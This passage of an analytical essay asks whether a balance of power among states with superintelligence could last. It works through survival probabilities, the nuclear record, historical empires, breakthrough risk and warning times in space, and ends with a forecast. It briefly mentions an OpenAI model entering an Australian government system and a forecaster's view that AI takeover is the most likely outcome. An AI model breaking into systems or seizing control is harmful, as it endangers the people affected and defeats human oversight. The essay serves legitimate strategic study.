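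Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

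US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the most specific promise the day after the summit, when he said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

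A promise to keep a human officer in control of attacks would be very hard to verify. A foreign inspector might see an officer approve an attack but couldn't tell whether the officer had made a real decision or had three seconds to accept a machine's advice. A state that secretly removed the officer could react faster than a rival that kept its word.

The incident channel needs much less trust, because a government can use a warning to protect its own networks even if it doubts the accompanying explanation. If OpenAI's model had entered a Chinese government system instead of an Australian one, Washington could have used the channel to tell Beijing. But the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident, so American officials could have decided that the break-in didn't count.

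## Whether a balance could last for centuries

Rival states that get through one year without a collapse have to do it again the next. If a balance has the same chance *r* of ending every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If a balance has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, it has a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a millennium. With any constant risk, however small, the balance will eventually fail.

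A balance could last indefinitely if the yearly risk of its collapse kept falling fast enough. Suppose the risk is 1% a year in the first decade and halves every decade after that. The yearly risks would never add up to more than 20%, and the balance would have an 82% chance of never ending.

| Yearly risk | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |
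| Always 0.1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1%, halving every decade until it reaches 0.01% | 82% | 75% | 30% |
| 1% in the first decade, a half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on | 75% | 59% | 47% |

Even if the yearly risk of collapse is low, the balance will eventually end unless that risk keeps falling quickly. If the risk falls to half its first value in the second year, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, the yearly risks still add up without limit, and the balance is certain to end one day. If the risk stops falling at 0.01% a year, perhaps because a reckless leader could always come to power somewhere, the balance will probably end within 10,000 years.

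Whether a balance lasts depends heavily on the risk in its early decades. If the yearly risk of collapse starts at *r* and halves every *T* years, the chance that the balance lasts forever is about exp(−2*rT*). With a starting risk of 1% that halves every 10 years, that chance is 82%. It drops to 37% if the risk instead starts at 5%, or if it starts at 1% but takes 50 years to halve.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell saw the same problem in nuclear weapons. In *The Last Essay*, dated 1967, he wrote that humanity had to choose conciliation over nothingness "not once, but throughout future ages until the sun grows cold".

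### Russell's forecast and the nuclear record

In a 1950 essay, as UnHerd recounts, Russell predicted that unless something unforeseeable happened, the twentieth century would end with humanity extinct, thrown back to barbarism or under a world government. *Solitary, Poor, Nasty, Brutish and Short* (Trainer, 2005) compares him with Thomas Hobbes, who wanted a ruler strong enough to stop citizens from killing one another, as Russell wanted for nations. But he thought world government was impossible unless communism was overthrown or conquered the world, according to Time's *Bright-Eyed Rationalism*, and he expected an atomic war once the Soviet Union had enough bombs.

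If Russell was 90% confident, that amounts to a risk of about 4.5% a year, which would have given the world only a 3% chance of getting from 1949 to 2026 without a nuclear war or a world government. At 1% a year the chance would have been 46%, and at 0.1% it would have been 93%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a risk as high as Russell's, but we can't use it to tell 1% from 0.1%. The difference matters because a balance has an even chance of ending within 69 years at 1% and within 693 years at 0.1%.

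One suggested reason for Russell's mistake is that weapons improved more slowly than he expected. He foresaw feverish technical development if organised states survived another world war. But hydrogen bombs, first tested in 1952, were still the most powerful weapons in 2000, and nobody had built a reliable defence against long-range missiles. If slow progress preserved the nuclear balance, superintelligence could bring back the conditions Russell feared.

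This explanation is only partly convincing. Weapons technology did not stagnate between 1950 and 1970, when the superpowers acquired hydrogen bombs, intercontinental missiles and missile submarines, and the submarines made retaliation more secure. The balance seems to have lasted because no invention made a disarming first strike look safe. Governments had some influence over this, since a 1972 treaty kept American and Soviet missile defences small for 30 years. Political leaders also came to see nuclear war as unwinnable, although some had talked in the 1950s as if they could win one.

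Luck may have helped too. Besides the false alarm that Petrov recognised in 1983, a training program made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack in 1979, and in 1995 Russian radar operators briefly took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile. If there have been ten such close calls and each had a 1% chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was about 90%. If each had a 10% chance, it was about 35%. It is hard to say how dangerous each one was, because something went wrong but somebody also caught the mistake.

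In 2008, the cryptographer Martin Hellman estimated the yearly risk of all-out nuclear war starting from a crisis like the one over Cuba, leaving out other routes to war. He counted three events in 50 years that could have led to such a crisis, and one that did, which gives about a 2% chance of a crisis each year. He put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at between 10% and 50%, and gave the same range for the chance that this grows into all-out war. Together, these figures give a yearly risk of between 0.02% and 0.5%. Deterrence would then have an 82% chance of lasting a millennium at the lower figure and less than a 1% chance at the higher one.

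### Balances that ended in empire

Some older balances lasted far longer than nuclear deterrence has so far. Many political scientists have argued that balances renew themselves, because when one state threatens to dominate, the others combine against it. Their evidence came mostly from modern Europe. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) examined eight cases from elsewhere: Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome (in two studies), ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) write in the companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History*, that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

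The 2007 study defines hegemony as one state effectively controlling the foreign policy of others, which is much looser than a singleton. Korea and Vietnam, for example, kept their own kings while they acknowledged China's emperor. The study's eight cases were also chosen from outside modern Europe, so they can't give a failure rate for balances in general. *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System* classifies the distribution of power in the ancient Middle East every ten years from 1500 to 700 BC and finds that systems with several great powers and systems with one were both common. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2009) challenged the 2007 study in *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?*. But Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and concluded that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of balance-of-power theory.

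A balance can work several times and then fail, as it did in ancient China. Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China* describes how the warring kingdoms combined successfully against Wei and later against Qi, but not against Qin, which conquered them all by 221 BC. If each bid for dominance has an 80% chance of failing, a balance has a 51% chance of surviving three bids and an 11% chance of surviving ten. Still, China's system of rival states lasted about five centuries before Qin's conquest.

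Motin's cases include two later periods when China was divided, so an essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2019) goes too far in claiming that the Chinese heartland never again became a struggle among several states. But a single empire came back after both periods. Elsewhere, empires have broken up and balances have formed again. Assyria dominated the Middle East before its enemies destroyed it around 610 BC.

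This kind of recovery may no longer be possible once a state has superintelligence. Suppose a balance lasts 500 years on average before an empire replaces it, and an empire lasts 200 years before it breaks up. The world would then spend 71% of its time in balance. If surveillance and loyal machines kept an empire from ever breaking up, the balance would not return after its first collapse.

Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balances fail. Threatened states leave the fighting to one another or join the likely winner for a share of the spoils, and they may not agree on which rival is the real danger. Empires also grow when rulers get better at governing distant land and when each conquest strengthens them for the next. Superintelligence could help a conqueror greatly with both. The conqueror could use machines to administer a captured country instead of finding thousands of loyal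 officials, and could have its factories making weapons for the next war within days.

Superintelligence might also remove an old obstacle to keeping up with rivals. Threatened kingdoms often failed to copy a rival's reforms because their own nobles or officials stood to lose from them. A state whose superintelligence ran its arms industry could copy a better method without persuading as many people.

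Europe kept its balance partly because new powers joined from outside. As Kaufman and colleagues recount, the historian Ludwig Dehio argued that Russia and the United States repeatedly helped stop a state at the centre from dominating the continent. No power on Earth would be outside a worldwide balance. Europe also had to fight enormous wars to stop Napoleon and Hitler. Its balance survived them, but a balance among states with nuclear weapons and superintelligence might not survive even one war on that scale.

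### Another breakthrough

A new invention can also end a balance. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns of a second technological transition after the arrival of machine intelligence. This might be a much more powerful kind of AI or a new way of making weapons.

If new inventions are what threatens the balance, the risk depends on the number of inventions rather than the number of years. If each major breakthrough has a 10% chance of ending the balance, the balance has a 59% chance of surviving five breakthroughs and a 12% chance of surviving 20. Superintelligences that did a century's research in five years would therefore face a century's worth of this risk in those five years. If anything, the risk would be higher, because rivals would have less time to respond to each discovery.

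*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, argues that a later breakthrough needn't be decisive. It is about competing AIs, but most of its reasoning also applies to states. A discovery takes time to turn into power. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in 1938, but the first atomic bomb didn't explode until July 1945. During such a delay, rivals that start from the same scientific knowledge can make similar discoveries. They only need to be able to block an attempt at domination, which Wu thinks usually takes less time than becoming able to dominate.

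But the atomic bomb is a less reassuring example than it seems. Hahn and Strassmann published their result, and physicists in several countries confirmed it within weeks. A government whose superintelligence found something equally important would probably keep it secret. No one found a good defence against the bomb, either. The Soviet Union restored the balance by building its own, which took four years, and it needed longer still before it could threaten American cities. After a future discovery, rivals might not have that long to catch up.

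### If there is nothing left to invent

Breakthroughs may not go on for ever. No signal can travel faster than light, and no fuel can release more energy than its mass contains. If superintelligences came close to such limits, every state might eventually have the best weapons and defences that physics allows. The risk of a decisive invention would then fall towards zero, which is necessary for a lasting balance. Wu also expects diminishing returns to narrow the gaps between rivals before then.

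Whether this would save the balance depends on whether mature technology favours attack or defence. If the best possible defence beats the best possible attack, no government could conquer another, however hostile it was. If the best possible attack wins, each state would always be in danger of a disarming first strike. Nobody knows which is true. If there is a 50% chance that mature technology allows a balance, the chance of a balance lasting for ever can't be higher than 50%, no matter how well governments behave.

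States might also not know when invention had ended. After 30 years without a new weapon, a government could still fear that its rival had secretly developed one. That fear would probably fade after 300 years, but until then it could keep the arms race going.

Even with perfect and unchanging weapons, people could start a war, and several states could lose control of their machines in the same period. The risk from politics can fall for reasons unrelated to technology. Germany and France fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, and a fourth is now almost unimaginable. If rivals with superintelligence became that friendly, or bound themselves by treaties that none could secretly break, the yearly risk could become extremely small.

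Superintelligence might hinder this kind of change. A hostile regime could use it to prevent coups and uprisings, and perhaps to keep the same leaders alive for centuries. That would reduce the danger of a reckless successor, but also remove the hope of a more peaceful one. The Cold War ended largely because a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted different things from his predecessors.

### Distance and warning in space

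If states spread beyond Earth, distance could make surprise attacks much harder. Light from a launch reaches the victim before the weapon does, so for a weapon with speed *v* that crosses a distance *d*, with *c* the speed of light, the longest possible warning is

*d*/*v* − *d*/*c*.

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents on Earth. Mars is 225 million kilometres away on average, so a weapon travelling at 100 kilometres a second would take 26 days to get there, while light from its launch would arrive in 12.5 minutes. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away. A weapon crossing that distance at a tenth of the speed of light would give up to 38 years' warning, but at 99% of the speed of light it would give only about two weeks. The target would get this warning only if it noticed the launch, which an attacker would try to hide.

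A laser gives no warning, because its beam arrives together with the first sign of the attack. But the beam spreads as it travels, and at the distance of Mars, infrared light from a ten-metre mirror would cover a spot some 50 kilometres wide and be too weak to do much damage. The attacker would also be aiming at an old image, because 25 minutes would pass between light leaving the target and the beam arriving, and the target could move in that time.

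Distance would also protect the ability to retaliate. An attacker can't know where a moving ship will be when a weapon arrives decades later, so destroying every ship around several stars at once would be close to impossible. Planets and large settlements would remain easy targets. A one-tonne object that hit Earth at a tenth of the speed of light would release as much energy as about 100 megatons of TNT, twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested.

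But distance also hides preparations. News from the nearest star is 4.2 years old when it arrives. If a rival's industry there doubled every year, it would be about 18 times as large as it was when the news was sent, and inspectors sent to check would take even longer to get there. If it doubled every century, it would be only 3% larger. Expansion into space would therefore make a balance much safer after growth had slowed than while it was explosive. And states would first have to get through the stage that Gubrud feared, when their machines crowded together near Earth.

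Distant settlements might become independent, since a government that had to wait more than eight years for a reply could hardly control them closely. They could then help sustain a balance between the older powers, as Russia and America did in Europe. Each would also be another owner of superintelligence and could turn reckless, but its distance would make it less dangerous to everyone else.

### A forecast in numbers

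One published forecast gives about a 17% chance that a single state ends up dominant, a 25% chance of a multipolar outcome, and a 58% chance of a catastrophe in which humanity is destroyed or loses power over its future. The forecast starts from the present race, before any state has a superintelligence, and depends on what the leading project tries to achieve and how dangerous the attempt is.

| What the leader tries for | Chance that it tries | Chance that the attempt avoids catastrophe | Chance of both |
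|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant state | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, or 17% |
| Several powers | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

That leaves a 7/12 chance of catastrophe, or 58%. The forecaster thinks a bid for dominance is more likely to end badly because it requires secrecy and speed, which leave little time for safety, and because rivals could attack if they found out.

The forecaster gives reasons for these estimates, but none of the probabilities comes from data, and modest changes to them alter the forecast. If a bid for dominance had an even chance of avoiding catastrophe, one dominant state would become the more likely good outcome, at 33%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 42%. If the leader were equally likely to seek dominance or a multipolar balance, the chance of a multipolar outcome would rise to 37.5% and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 50%. One reader objected that the forecast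 seemed to assume AI would give a state a decisive advantage before AI became a danger to everyone. The forecaster replied that the most likely outcome was an AI takeover while nations were still trying to beat one another.

The calculation also leaves out some plausible outcomes. A state might try to dominate, fail, and end up in a balance with its rivals. Or it might try to share power but lose to a rival that didn't.

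The 25% also includes outcomes other than a lasting balance among states that each own a superintelligence. An outcome counts as multipolar if it lasts until the end of this century. A balance that formed in 2035 and then ran a constant 1% yearly risk of collapse would have a 52% chance of reaching 2100, and if it did, it would probably collapse within the next century. Some of the forecaster's examples aren't balances of this kind. In one, the nuclear powers build a single superintelligence in a shared complex. In another, superintelligences enforce a treaty that prevents any nation from ever taking over much of the rest. Both could be singletons by Bostrom's definition.

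If catastrophe is excluded, the forecast gives a 60% chance of several powers and a 40% chance of one. This split mostly reflects the forecaster's view that bids for dominance usually end in disaster. It is very little evidence of how long several powers could hold each other in check after avoiding disaster, so it offers little reassurance to states that have already kept control of their superintelligences.
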